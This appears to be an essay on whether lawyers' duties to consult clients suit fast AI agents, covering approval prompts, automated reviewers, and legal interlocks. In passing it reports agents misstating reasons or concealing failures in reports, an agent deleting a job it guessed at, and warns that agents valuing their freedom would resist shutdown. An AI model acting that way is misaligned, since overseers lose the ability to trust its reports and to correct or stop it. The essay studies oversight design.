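# Where the lawyer-client consultation model breaks down for fast, high-volume AI agents

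## How lawyers consult their clients, and how AI agents ask their users

Professional rules require lawyers to consult their clients about important choices, which means giving clients enough information, early enough, to influence those choices. AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things, with little human involvement. Like lawyers, they act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, which is the client for a lawyer and the user for an agent.

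Legal scholars have started to ask what AI developers could borrow from the law of such relationships. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that earlier writers mostly treated law as a way to judge when an AI system misbehaves and neglected it as a source of worked-out solutions for the system to imitate. The lawyer's duty to consult looks like a good candidate for imitation, because every designer of an AI agent has to decide when the agent should stop and ask. Bar rules don't bind software, so the rules below apply to AI agents only by analogy.

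### What a lawyer must take to the client

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct as a template for states. Each state adopts its own rules for the lawyers it licenses, usually the ABA text with some changes, and those lawyers must follow the state's version.

Model Rule 1.2(a) divides authority between lawyer and client, and Minnesota adopted it almost word for word. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority*, a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and must consult the client about the means of pursuing them. The lawyer may also take any action the representation impliedly authorises. For example, a tenant facing eviction decides whether to try to stay in the apartment or only seek three more months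 and the deposit back. Whether to file a motion on Tuesday or telephone the landlord's lawyer first is a question of means.

The client decides whether to settle a case and, in a criminal case, what plea to enter, whether to waive a jury trial and whether to testify, even if the lawyer disagrees. Some states have changed this list of reserved decisions and the wording around it. The American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a state-by-state chart, lists Arizona, Delaware and Idaho with the model text unchanged, while Alaska also reserves the decision to appeal in a criminal case. In Connecticut, if an insurer or other third party must by contract pay for the defence and cover the loss, and chooses to settle at no cost to the client, the rule treats the client as having agreed, unless the client revokes that agreement or the contract provides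 otherwise. So an arrangement made beforehand can pass even a reserved decision to someone else. The Kansas Supreme Court's *Kansas Rules of Professional Conduct* gives the client a right to consult about the means "which the lawyer shall choose to pursue", which makes it fairly clear that the lawyer normally chooses them.

The line between objectives and means sometimes cannot be drawn clearly, according to the official comments to the Kansas rules, which guide lawyers without adding obligations. The comments that the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes with Rule 1.2 explain that, when choosing means, clients normally defer to the lawyer on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to the client on expense and on concern for third persons whom the action might harm. If the two still disagree, the rule does not determine whose view prevails, but the client may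 discharge the lawyer, and the lawyer may withdraw if the disagreement is fundamental.

Model Rule 1.4 governs the flow of information. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.4 Communication*, which again follows the ABA text, a lawyer must do five things:

- tell the client promptly about any decision that needs the client's informed consent;
- consult reasonably about the means;
- keep the client reasonably informed about the status of the matter;
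- answer reasonable requests for information;
- raise the subject when the client expects help that the law or the rules forbid.

A second paragraph of the rule sets the general standard that a lawyer must explain a matter as far as is reasonably necessary for the client to make informed decisions. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* requires the explanation to cover the legal and practical aspects of a matter and the alternative courses of action.

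The amount of explanation a lawyer owes a client depends on the work. According to the comments to Rule 1.4, a lawyer who has time to explain a proposed agreement should review all its important provisions with the client before accepting it. A litigator should explain the general strategy and the prospects of success, and should ordinarily consult the client on tactics that are likely to cost a lot or to injure or coerce others. Lawyers ordinarily do not have to describe trial or negotiation strategy in detail.

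Informed consent is stricter than consultation. The Kansas Supreme Court defines it as agreement to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. Consent usually requires an affirmative response, and a lawyer generally may not infer it from a client's silence. A client with experience of similar decisions normally needs less explanation. For most decisions about how to pursue the client's goals, the lawyer needs to consult the client reasonably but does not need informed consent.

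Whether a lawyer must consult the client before acting depends on how important the action is and how feasible it is to reach the client. During a trial, for instance, the lawyer may have to act first and inform the client afterwards. For a stream of routine matters, lawyer and client may agree on occasional reports. The client may also give standing authority at the outset, which is permission to take specific actions without further consultation. The lawyer may rely on it until circumstances change materially, and the client may revoke it at any time.

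### How an AI agent works, and where it can ask

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes an AI agent as a language model surrounded by software that supplies planning, memory and tools. The user states a goal and the model breaks it into smaller tasks. The model then proposes an action, such as a search, a database query or a payment made with the user's credentials, in a form that the software can execute. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model judges the task finished. Storage outside the model holds information that the agent will need later. In Kolt's example, an agent arranging an overseas holiday would have to choose a destination that suits the traveller's tastes and budget, then book flights and rooms, obtain a visa and arrange for someone to look after the house.

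A user's goal seldom determines every choice needed to reach it. Boeglin imagines a user who tells ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500, when the top-rated room costs $1,000. An equally good and much cheaper room is available in the neighbouring city. Which one to book depends on whether the user is going to the race, which the user hasn't specified. A lawyer would ask the client, and an agent can also ask its user, whether before starting, before a particular action, or afterwards.

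Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides for all three, and its plan mode covers the first. In this mode the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but it normally cannot edit the user's source code until the user approves. The user can edit the plan in a text editor, ask the agent to reconsider it, or approve it and choose how closely to supervise the work that follows. This resembles a lawyer's conversation with a client at the start of a case, when the client hears the general strategy and can still change the aim.

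The second point comes after the model proposes an action and before the software carries it out. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops there before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network, and shows a prompt asking the user to allow or refuse that one action. Users can give standing authority through a settings file, with rules that approve some kinds of action in advance and block others. Most users no longer start with this prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would default to an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action in the user's place.

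The third point is the report. Claude Code's users can let the agent edit files freely and look over the changes later. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight that return their work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that enter the main code only when a person merges them. The reader of a pull request can therefore still decide whether to accept the work. A report that the agent has already sent an email or paid an invoice leaves the reader less to decide, but it can affect what the agent does next and sometimes comes in time to undo the damage.

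### Four jobs that consultation does

The four purposes below are a working breakdown with no official standing, because Rules 1.2 and 1.4 do not list their purposes. Each matters to a principal for a different reason, and an arrangement that serves one well may serve another badly.

Consultation lets the principal set the goals. Rule 1.2(a) protects this function more firmly than any other, by giving the client control of objectives and reserving certain decisions to the client. In the hotel example, too, the agent cannot choose correctly between two good rooms without learning something that only the user knows.

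Consultation also catches the agent's mistakes, as when a client reads a draft letter and finds the wrong date in it. This purpose isn't in the text of the two rules. The check works only if the principal knows enough, and is attentive enough, to notice the mistake. A client will spot a wrong date more easily than a wrong argument about jurisdiction.

A client may revoke a lawyer's standing authority or dismiss the lawyer, but can use those powers sensibly only if they know how the matter is going. Lawyers therefore have a duty to keep clients informed even when there is nothing to decide. Users likewise need information to judge when to interrupt an agent or switch it off. A report after the fact may serve this purpose quite well, though it comes too late for the user to set the goals of work the agent has already finished.

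Finally, consultation settles who is responsible. If a client turns down a settlement after a proper explanation and the jury awards less, the client is responsible for that decision, and the lawyer remains responsible for the explanation. Under the Kansas comments, a lawyer who does not personally inform the client takes the risk that the client knew too little to give valid consent. Responsibility passes to the client only if the client has been informed. Clicking "yes" on a prompt can look like the same transfer of responsibility even when the user has learned very little from it.

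### One night's work

Suppose the owner of a small firm selling catering equipment tells an AI agent, at seven in the evening, to move the firm's customer records to a new hosting company and renew its supplier contracts, and then goes home. The task could easily take hundreds of separate actions, most of which involve nothing the owner would see as a choice. The table lists eight that do involve a choice, sorted by how the rules for lawyers would apply if a lawyer were doing the work.

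| Choice that comes up overnight | What it turns on | What a lawyer would do |
|---|---|---|
| In what order to copy the records, and with which program | Technical means | Decide alone |
| Whether to buy more storage, because the records take up more room than expected | Expense | Decide alone if the cost is trivial, otherwise ask |
| Whether to use the new host's cheaper servers in another country | Concern for third persons, the customers | Ask |
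| Whether to delete the old copy once the move is done | Importance, since nobody can undo it | Ask |
| Whether to renew a contract at the same price on the same terms | The owner's own instruction | Sign, then report |
| Whether to accept a 14 per cent price rise and a three-year commitment | Expense, and important provisions of an agreement | Go through the terms with the owner before signing |
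| Whether to threaten a supplier with late payment to get a discount | A tactic that may injure or coerce others | Ask |
| Whether to drop a claim for damaged goods, which a supplier demands in return for renewing | Settlement, a reserved decision | Ask, unless the owner has already decided |

Deleting the old copy is hard to classify. It is a technical step of the kind clients leave to the professional, and a system administrator might do it without a thought at the end of a migration. The owner should still be asked because of the other test, the importance of the action, and because the deletion can easily wait until morning. The choice of servers abroad is hard to classify for a similar reason. It is one line in a menu on the hosting company's order form, and only someone who thinks about the customers would see that the owner should be asked.

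A careful lawyer would have dealt with some of these questions at seven o'clock instead of leaving them all for the night. The lawyer would have asked what the move was for, because an owner who wants to save money would make different choices later from one who distrusts the old host's security. The lawyer might then have obtained standing authority to sign any renewal with a price rise below five per cent, and an instruction to keep the old copy for a month. That would settle most of the questions in the table, but not how to answer the supplier who wants the claim dropped, because nobody foresaw that offer.

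An AI agent's response to that offer would depend on its settings. When Claude Code runs unattended with its current default settings, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has approved it in advance. If the owner had set up the overnight agent the same way, the offer would go unanswered until morning. A lawyer would also leave it unanswered, as long as the supplier was willing to wait.

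## The case for keeping consultation as the model

An AI agent that takes several hundred actions in a night cannot stop to ask about each one. Defenders of the consultation model can accept this, because lawyers never had a duty to ask about everything they do. A lawyer drafting a lease does not call the client about every clause. On this view, the trouble lies mostly with approval prompts like those in Claude Code's Manual mode, which are a poor imitation of consultation. A client deciding whether to settle hears about the risks and alternatives, while a user facing a prompt may see little more than a command and a pair of buttons. Defenders can therefore argue that software designers can learn from lawyers to ask fewer and better questions.

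### How the lawyer's duty bends

Some clients bring a lawyer hundreds of small, similar matters, as a chain of shops might with its unpaid invoices. For such work, the comments in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.4. Communications*, the state's version of Model Rule 1.4, allow "limited or occasional reporting" by arrangement with the client. The chain might get a monthly table of the sums recovered, and hear about a particular customer only if that customer sued. An AI agent renewing supplier contracts could similarly send one line each morning for every contract renewed on unchanged terms, and a separate message about anything else.

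The arrangement needs the client's agreement. Under the same comments, lawyers may not withhold information for their own interest or convenience, so they can't cut back on reports merely because writing them is tedious. Users of AI agents have often agreed to much less. The developer decides how often an agent asks by default, as Anthropic did when it made automated review the default in Claude Code, and a user who has never opened the settings hasn't agreed to any arrangement. A developer could fix this fairly easily by asking once, at the start, how the user wants to hear about routine work.

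Advance authority goes further, because it covers decisions that only the client may make. A lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client what it contains, unless the client has already indicated that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it. In the catering firm's case, the supplier would renew only if the firm dropped its claim for damaged goods. At seven o'clock the owner could have authorised the agent to give up any claim worth less than $300. The agent could then have answered the supplier overnight, although nobody had foreseen that particular offer. The owner would still have had to anticipate that a claim might come up.

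A client who delegates authority to a lawyer keeps the right to information. Under the comments to Kansas's Rule 1.4, which is worded differently from the ABA's, a lawyer should still keep such a client advised of the status of the matter.

The amount of information a lawyer gives can also vary with the client. Under Nebraska's comments, the client should have enough information to take part intelligently in decisions, to the extent the client is willing and able to do so. A lawyer may therefore, within limits, tell less to a client who wants to hear less. If the client is an organisation, the lawyer ordinarily deals with the appropriate officials rather than informing every member. This last point matters for companies that use AI agents, because the employee who typed the instruction may not be the right person to answer the agent's questions. A question about whether to threaten a supplier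 with late payment should probably go to the finance director, even if a trainee started the job.

### What the general law of agency adds

Lawyers are agents in an older legal sense, which covers anyone who acts for another person and under that person's control, including company directors and brokers. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes much of the American common law that governs such agents. Judges often follow it, though it is not binding by itself.

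Under Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent has authority to do what the principal has stated or implied, along with acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words used, that meaning is the reasonable one. Otherwise, the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the agent's position would in context, which includes the agent's fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) presents this implied authority as the law's solution for agents who must act without a full specification of what the principal wants.

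Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe handing your assistant a document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. You say it is urgent and pick up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx overnight for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, given the urgency and the lack of any other direction, and you would have to repay the $150 if the assistant had paid it. Desai and Riedl also cite a hypothetical AI agent that is told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a ticket to Japan. The ticket might help get the ingredients, but no reasonable person would think the user had agreed to it.

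Implied authority can commit a principal to a lot. According to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), a federal appeals court cited the Restatement's commentary on section 2.02 in a case about whether terms printed on shingle packages bound homeowners whose roofers had ordered and opened them. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" on a hosting company's order form puts its user in a position similar to the homeowners'.

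Agency law lets agents interpret their instructions but sometimes requires them to consult the principal. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platform to use, which customers to target or how to market to them. Under the Restatement, as Kolt reads it, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and in some circumstances must ask for clarification. Section 8.11 also requires the agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts it knows or should know, if it knows the principal would want them or if they are material to its work.

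The duty to inform works well for the choice of servers abroad in the overnight example. An agent that learns the cheaper option would move customer records to another country has enough reason to tell the owner, because the owner would want to know. The agent doesn't first have to decide whether the choice concerns objectives or means.

Researchers have looked for a technical counterpart to the duty to clarify. Kolt points to proposals to train agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which should make them more likely to ask.

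### Fiduciary duties for software

Desai and Riedl do not want courts to apply existing agency law to AI agents. Software cannot consent to a relationship with a person, and the prospect of damages does not restrain it as it would a human agent. They treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering that satisfies that specification.

Desai and Riedl think software has an advantage over human agents in the duty to inform, because developers can require it to pass information to its principal "with little room to disobey". For example, a developer can write a payment tool so that no payment goes through until the user has seen the amount, whatever the model proposes. Desai and Riedl also want agents to offer explanations before they act as well as after a mistake, so that users can prevent an action and not just try to reverse it. Both ideas build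 consultation into the product.

Fixed rules cover only what a programmer can describe beforehand. A rule that the user must see every payment above $200 is easy to enforce. But the facts a user would want to know are too varied to list, so the model has to recognise them. For example, if a supplier's renewal email drops the warranty without notice, a rule about payments won't alert the user.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a design procedure. The designer first determines the context in which the system will work and the people it will serve, which are partly legal questions that come before any technical ones. The designer then assesses those people's best interests, combining them if there are several people whose interests may differ. Finally, the designer must make the system loyal to those interests and careful by the standards of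 its field.

Benthall and Shekman list the narrower duties that follow from loyalty and care in different lines of work. Lawyers must communicate with their clients, and health professionals must obtain informed consent. For AI assistants, they list a duty to make "adequate requests of user input", which they take from earlier literature and which no law yet imposes.

Benthall and Shekman's reason for wanting fiduciary duties only partly supports the case for consultation. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, and most users do not read the ones they click through. A system trained to increase clicks on advertisements can even learn to present choices so that users give uninformed consent. Fiduciary duties cover what contracts and consent miss because they apply where the principal agreed to nothing specific, and because someone can review the agent's conduct afterwards.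 So for Benthall and Shekman, asking the user is one duty among several, and the others matter most where asking has failed. A defender of consultation can accept that, since lawyers also owe their clients loyalty and competence, and a signed consent form does not excuse them from either.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) extends the argument to chatbots that people consult about money, health and personal troubles. Erickson argues that because companies design these chatbots to feel like advisers, the companies owe users what advisers owe: attention to their best interests, disclosure of conflicts and protection of their privacy. A company that takes money from payday lenders, for instance, would have to disclose this when a user asks its chatbot about small-business loans. The consultation model is most useful in cases like this, where the user could not have discovered the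 conflict by reading the answer more carefully.

Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot owe duties by placing the duties on the companies that design and deploy it. Erickson answers the objection that the duties are impractical by arguing that law firms and medical offices could have made the same complaint, yet they manage to comply. That second answer is weaker for agents that act. A law firm meets its duties with only as many clients and decisions as its staff can handle, which does not show that anyone could meet them at hundreds of decisions a night. Erickson also suggests that a chatbot could ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation. A person who starts twenty conversations a day would then answer the same question twenty times, whereas a lawyer would ask once and treat the answer as standing authority.

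### Better ways of asking

Anyone who defends consultation has to deal with the fact that people often oversee agents badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. A user has to follow the agent's plan, its tools, and output that it generates faster than anyone can review. Attention slips and the user starts approving out of habit, a problem called approval fatigue. Over time, people who no longer do a task themselves also lose the skill needed to judge whether the agent has done it properly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

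They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approvals as evidence that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, making careful checking even harder.

The evidence for all this is uneven. Some comes from older forms of automation, and some from people using chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues cite one study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent. In another, more relevant study, experienced programmers who oversaw coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Nobody has yet observed the whole feedback loop in a deployed product, and Mitchell and colleagues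 present it as a possibility.

They propose supporting the overseer, and they collect many aids from earlier research on attention, decision-making and automation. They do not measure the time, so the last column of the table, which lists some of these aids, is inferred from what each aid involves.

| Aid | How it works | Likely effect on the person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | The user records a view before seeing the agent's proposal | Adds to each decision |
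| Reasoning probe | At a high-stakes moment, the interface asks what assumption the approval rests on | Adds to each decision |
| Action gating | The agent cannot take a consequential step without explicit verification, and may offer alternatives | Adds to a few decisions |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Saves |
| Bounded autonomy | A specification fixes what the agent may do without approval | Saves |
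| Automated pre-checks | Software verifies whatever needs no human judgement | Saves |
| Canaries | Someone plants known errors to see whether the user catches them | Adds a little |
| Breaks, rotation and unaided practice | Overseers rest, change tasks and regularly do the work without AI | Adds, or requires more people |

Several of these resemble what a good lawyer does anyway. A lawyer may ask a client to name an acceptable figure before revealing the other side's offer, so that the offer does not influence the answer. The overnight agent could likewise ask the owner what price rise is acceptable before showing the 14 per cent the supplier wants. Batch review is close to going through an agreement with the client once, from beginning to end.

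Mitchell and colleagues think that neither a single aid nor better software alone would be enough. People seldom study explanations in detail, and explanations draw on the same capacities that heavy use of agents wears down. No interface can refresh someone at the end of a long session, so employers have to arrange breaks and rotation, and stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. The aids also have drawbacks. Tracking how quickly employees approve things is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

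Some companies already let users do more than approve or refuse an agent's action. Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building AI agents, lets users confirm a proposed action. It also has a feature called return of control, which lets them change the action's details or add information before it goes ahead. With return of control, the catering firm's owner could see the draft renewal, change the three-year commitment to one year and let it proceed. With a simple confirmation prompt, the owner would have to accept the three years or refuse the renewal. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, similarly lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

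When OpenAI released its browsing agent Operator in 2025, the level of supervision depended on the stakes. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Singapore's guidance on AI agents recommends that organisations set checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-defined boundaries. This list resembles the importance test for lawyers, and both would cover the deletion of the old customer records.

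Agents could also need fewer approvals as they prove reliable. Clients treat lawyers this way, and may read every letter from a new lawyer but hardly any from one who has served them for ten years.

### What the asking costs

Much of agency law depends on what the agent knows, and this part of the law transfers least well to AI agents. If a letter in the file mentions a filing deadline, a court can decide that the lawyer should have known about it because a competent lawyer would have noticed it. That test is hard to apply to a model. Kolt observes that researchers still do not know how to establish what knowledge a model retains or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. Asking the agent may not help, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misstated the reasons for their actions or wrote reports that concealed failures.

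Kolt mentions legal scholars who would judge AI agents by objective standards, because the agents have no intentions to examine. If a developer kept a record of every text the agent received, an investigator could ask whether a competent assistant who had read the same emails would have told the owner about the warranty. That would help settle blame, although who would have to pay is a separate problem. The owner has a greater need for the agent to notice the missing warranty at two in the morning, and the record would not make it do that.

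A second difficulty is that even an agent that noticed everything would take up the principal's time with its questions. People delegate so they can do something else, and Kolt acknowledges that seeking clarification can undermine the value of delegating. In the overnight example, up to six of the eight choices call for the owner. If each takes ten minutes to understand properly, the owner spends up to an hour on one night's work, which is probably worthwhile for moving a firm's records and renewing its contracts. If the owner has five such jobs running every night, the questions take up to five hours a day.

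Better interfaces cannot give the owner more time that day. As the table shows, most of the aids that make people more careful also make them slower, and breaks and unaided practice take time away from answering questions. Batch review saves time without taking choices from the user, but only until the batches grow so large that people skim them. Bounded autonomy and automated pre-checks, the other two aids that save time, do so by leaving the person fewer decisions. So as the jobs multiply, the owner depends less on how well the agent asks questions and more on the limits and instructions given at seven o'clock.

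## The case for limits set in advance and automated review

If the catering firm's owner will end up depending on the limits set at seven o'clock, it may make sense to design the whole arrangement around them. The owner would decide in advance what the agent may do, software would check each action against those decisions, and the agent would only occasionally ask the owner a question. Much of this reasoning comes from Kolt, although he does not reject consultation.

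### Why the usual controls weaken

Kolt draws on the economics of delegation and the law of agency. An agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and may want something different. Lawyers and economists deal with this mainly through incentives before the work starts, monitoring during it, and enforcement afterwards. Kolt argues that they developed all three with human agents in mind.

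Paying a salesperson commission works because the salesperson wants money. An AI agent pursues whatever its developers trained it to pursue, so a bonus or a fine will not necessarily change what it does. Developers could train it to value its own funds, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Incentives also can't fix a lack of competence, which is the problem in many cases. A chief executive who profits at the shareholders' expense knows what they want, whereas an AI customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case lacks the competence to get it right. Kolt does note limited but growing evidence that AI models sometimes pursue something like self-interest.

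Principals could never fully monitor even human agents, because they often hire people for skills they lack themselves. AI agents are harder to monitor because they can act faster and in greater numbers than anyone can follow, and they sometimes take actions that surprise even their developers. Kolt cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on why it is circular to rely on people to check systems designed to outperform people.

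Enforcement depends on the agent having something to lose. A dishonest broker may lose clients, money, a licence or even liberty, and that risk keeps other brokers honest. By default, an AI agent values none of these. The principal can still switch the agent off, although this may be expensive once a business depends on it. If developers tried to make punishment work by training agents to value their own freedom, the agents would have a motive to resist being switched off. Kolt therefore suggests that liability could instead influence the people who build, deploy and use agents.

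A principal who cannot rely on commission or the threat of dismissal has more reason than a lawyer's client to check an agent's choices before it acts on them. But the speed and volume of those choices make such checks impractical.

Kolt traces the worry about speed to MIT professor Norbert Wiener, who wrote in *Science* in 1960 about machines whose actions are so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to intervene in time. Wiener warned that anyone using such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Kolt also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says people commonly leave out something they care about, and a system that optimises everything else may push the missing item to an extreme. For example, an owner might ask for the cheapest hosting and forget to mention customers' privacy.

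Setting limits is a more modest task than getting the purpose exactly right. The owner lists some things the agent must not do, however it interprets the job, and does not have to describe everything a good outcome involves.

### Limits on machines that trade

Stockbrokers faced this problem before AI agents existed, because nobody can approve every order that an automated trading system sends. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders, and orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, before they reach the market. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

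The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a broker with inadequate controls lost more than $460 million. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August that server ran old code that could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending orders. While handling 212 small customer orders, it caused over four million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with roughly $3.5 billion in shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions.

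Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, but had not connected it to anything that would stop new orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it displayed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the faulty code before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. In effect, Knight was relying on people to notice a fault and work out its cause while the system kept trading.

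Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. One trading group at the firm already had a control that automatically shut down some strategies when losses passed a set figure.

A working limit would have capped Knight's loss, though not prevented it, without anyone having to find the faulty server or understand the fault. This is the main attraction of limits where machines act faster than people. But limits only cover the cases that their designers foresee. Knight also had a control on order prices, which did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

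Trading limits are unusually easy to write because software only has to compare an order with a threshold. Limits on deleting old customer records or dropping a claim for damaged goods are harder to write, because software has to interpret both the action and the owner's instructions.

### How auto mode replaces the approval prompt

Developers of AI agents have expected for some time to ask users for approval less often. AutoGPT, an early agent from 2023, needed the user's consent for certain actions, but Kolt notes that its developers intended to relax this requirement as the project progressed. Claude Code's auto mode develops the same idea further. The agent works under standing authority, and an automated reviewer checks its riskier actions. If the reviewer keeps refusing, the agent goes back to the user. It also reports on the finished work.

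Under the design in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read and search files without review. It may also edit files inside its project without review, because version control keeps earlier versions of each file and lets the user inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions, including running shell commands, making web requests and creating further agents to share the work, go to the reviewer before they take effect.

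The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because they might include misleading text from outsiders. The reviewer is like a senior lawyer who checks a junior's proposed steps against the client's letters without reading the junior's arguments for them.

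With this restriction, if the agent proposes to delete a job by number, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. When Anthropic included the agent's commentary and the results of earlier actions, the reviewer did worse on a test of overreaching actions. When it withheld the user's messages along with that material, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private place.

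The reviewer applies more than twenty default rules, which cover irreversible destruction, sending internal data outside, weakening security, and acting on shared systems without the usual checks. Users can add rules, make exceptions and list the outside services they trust. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. It is also instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

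The reviewer's standard is stricter than agency law's rule on implied authority. In one incident on which Anthropic based its design, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A human assistant might claim implied authority for a reasonable guess, but auto mode should block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

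Users cannot override some rules while auto mode is on. To send code or secrets to an outside destination that the rules forbid, they must switch modes or run the command themselves. These hard limits resemble the decisions a lawyer must leave to the client, except that the developer has chosen which ones to reserve.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. The agent may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode switches to manual approval. If nobody is there to answer, Anthropic's software ends the process instead. The catering firm's owner could then arrive in the morning to find only half the customer records moved. Stopping is safer than letting the agent continue, but it could still disrupt the day's business.

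The threshold depends on how often the reviewer refuses, whereas a lawyer's duty depends on how important the decision is. Three blocked attempts to install a minor program would trigger the threshold, but two blocked attempts to delete the only copy of the customer records would not. Below the threshold, the agent largely decides whether to tell the user about a blocked action during the job.

The user otherwise learns what happened from the finished work and the record of the session. Kolt thinks AI agents could be easier to govern than people when it comes to records, because developers can make software log everything it does. He supports proposals for such logs, continuous monitoring, and identifiers that show when an AI agent was involved in a transaction. But a complete log of several hundred actions is more useful to an investigator than to an owner with ten minutes before opening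 time, so the owner would also need a summary.

Auto mode has spread quickly. It became the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, except where the user or an administrator had fixed a different setting. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. The switch has been slower for Enterprise customers. In August Anthropic hoped to move them within about a month, but in October it was still promising to email their administrators before the change.

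### Judgment written in advance

Auto mode's limits are product settings, which may have little legal effect on anyone outside the user's organisation. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (November 2026) propose making such limits part of the law that binds the parties. Organisations would register each AI agent to an identified legal person and write the agent's authority into contracts and permissions in both ordinary language and code. A checkpoint called a legal interlock would check each proposed act against these documents before it took effect.

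The interlock has four verdicts: allow, deny, forward and escalate. Only escalation takes up the time of the person responsible for the agent. That person receives a fixed description of the act and the authority behind it. If they approve, the interlock carries out exactly that act.

Ordinary code can apply some precise clauses, such as a ceiling on price rises. For a vaguer standard, such as whether a message about prices misleads customers, a designated evaluator would assess the act against the clause's wording. The parties can use both checks and send a person any act that passes the code but appears to break the standard. This could help when a supplier quietly drops a warranty from a renewal, because the price would pass the coded test but the missing warranty might conflict with an instruction to renew on equivalent terms.

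Blycha and colleagues also limit how many questions the person receives. The owner's instructions would set a maximum rate of escalations, and if the agent exceeded it, the interlock would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Auto mode instead reacts to trouble by bringing back approval prompts, which may leave a tired user with many decisions at once.

They also expect the system to learn. A model trained on the responsible person's past decisions could refuse more acts or send more for approval, but it could not approve anything the documents forbid. If the person always approved a certain kind of act, the model could propose a change to the documents, which the person would approve once. Clients similarly give trusted lawyers wider standing authority, but here the client would see the change in writing.

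The arrangement relies on several layers of checking. If two independent checks each miss 17 per cent of improper acts, together they miss about 3 per cent (0.17 × 0.17). Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the gain shrinks when the checks tend to fail on the same cases. They cite research in which language models rated their own output higher than other models' output, and suggest that the learned check use a different model from the agent.

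All of this is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions and treat the quality of the responsible person's judgment as outside the system. The work of deciding moves to the drafting stage.

### What the reviewer misses

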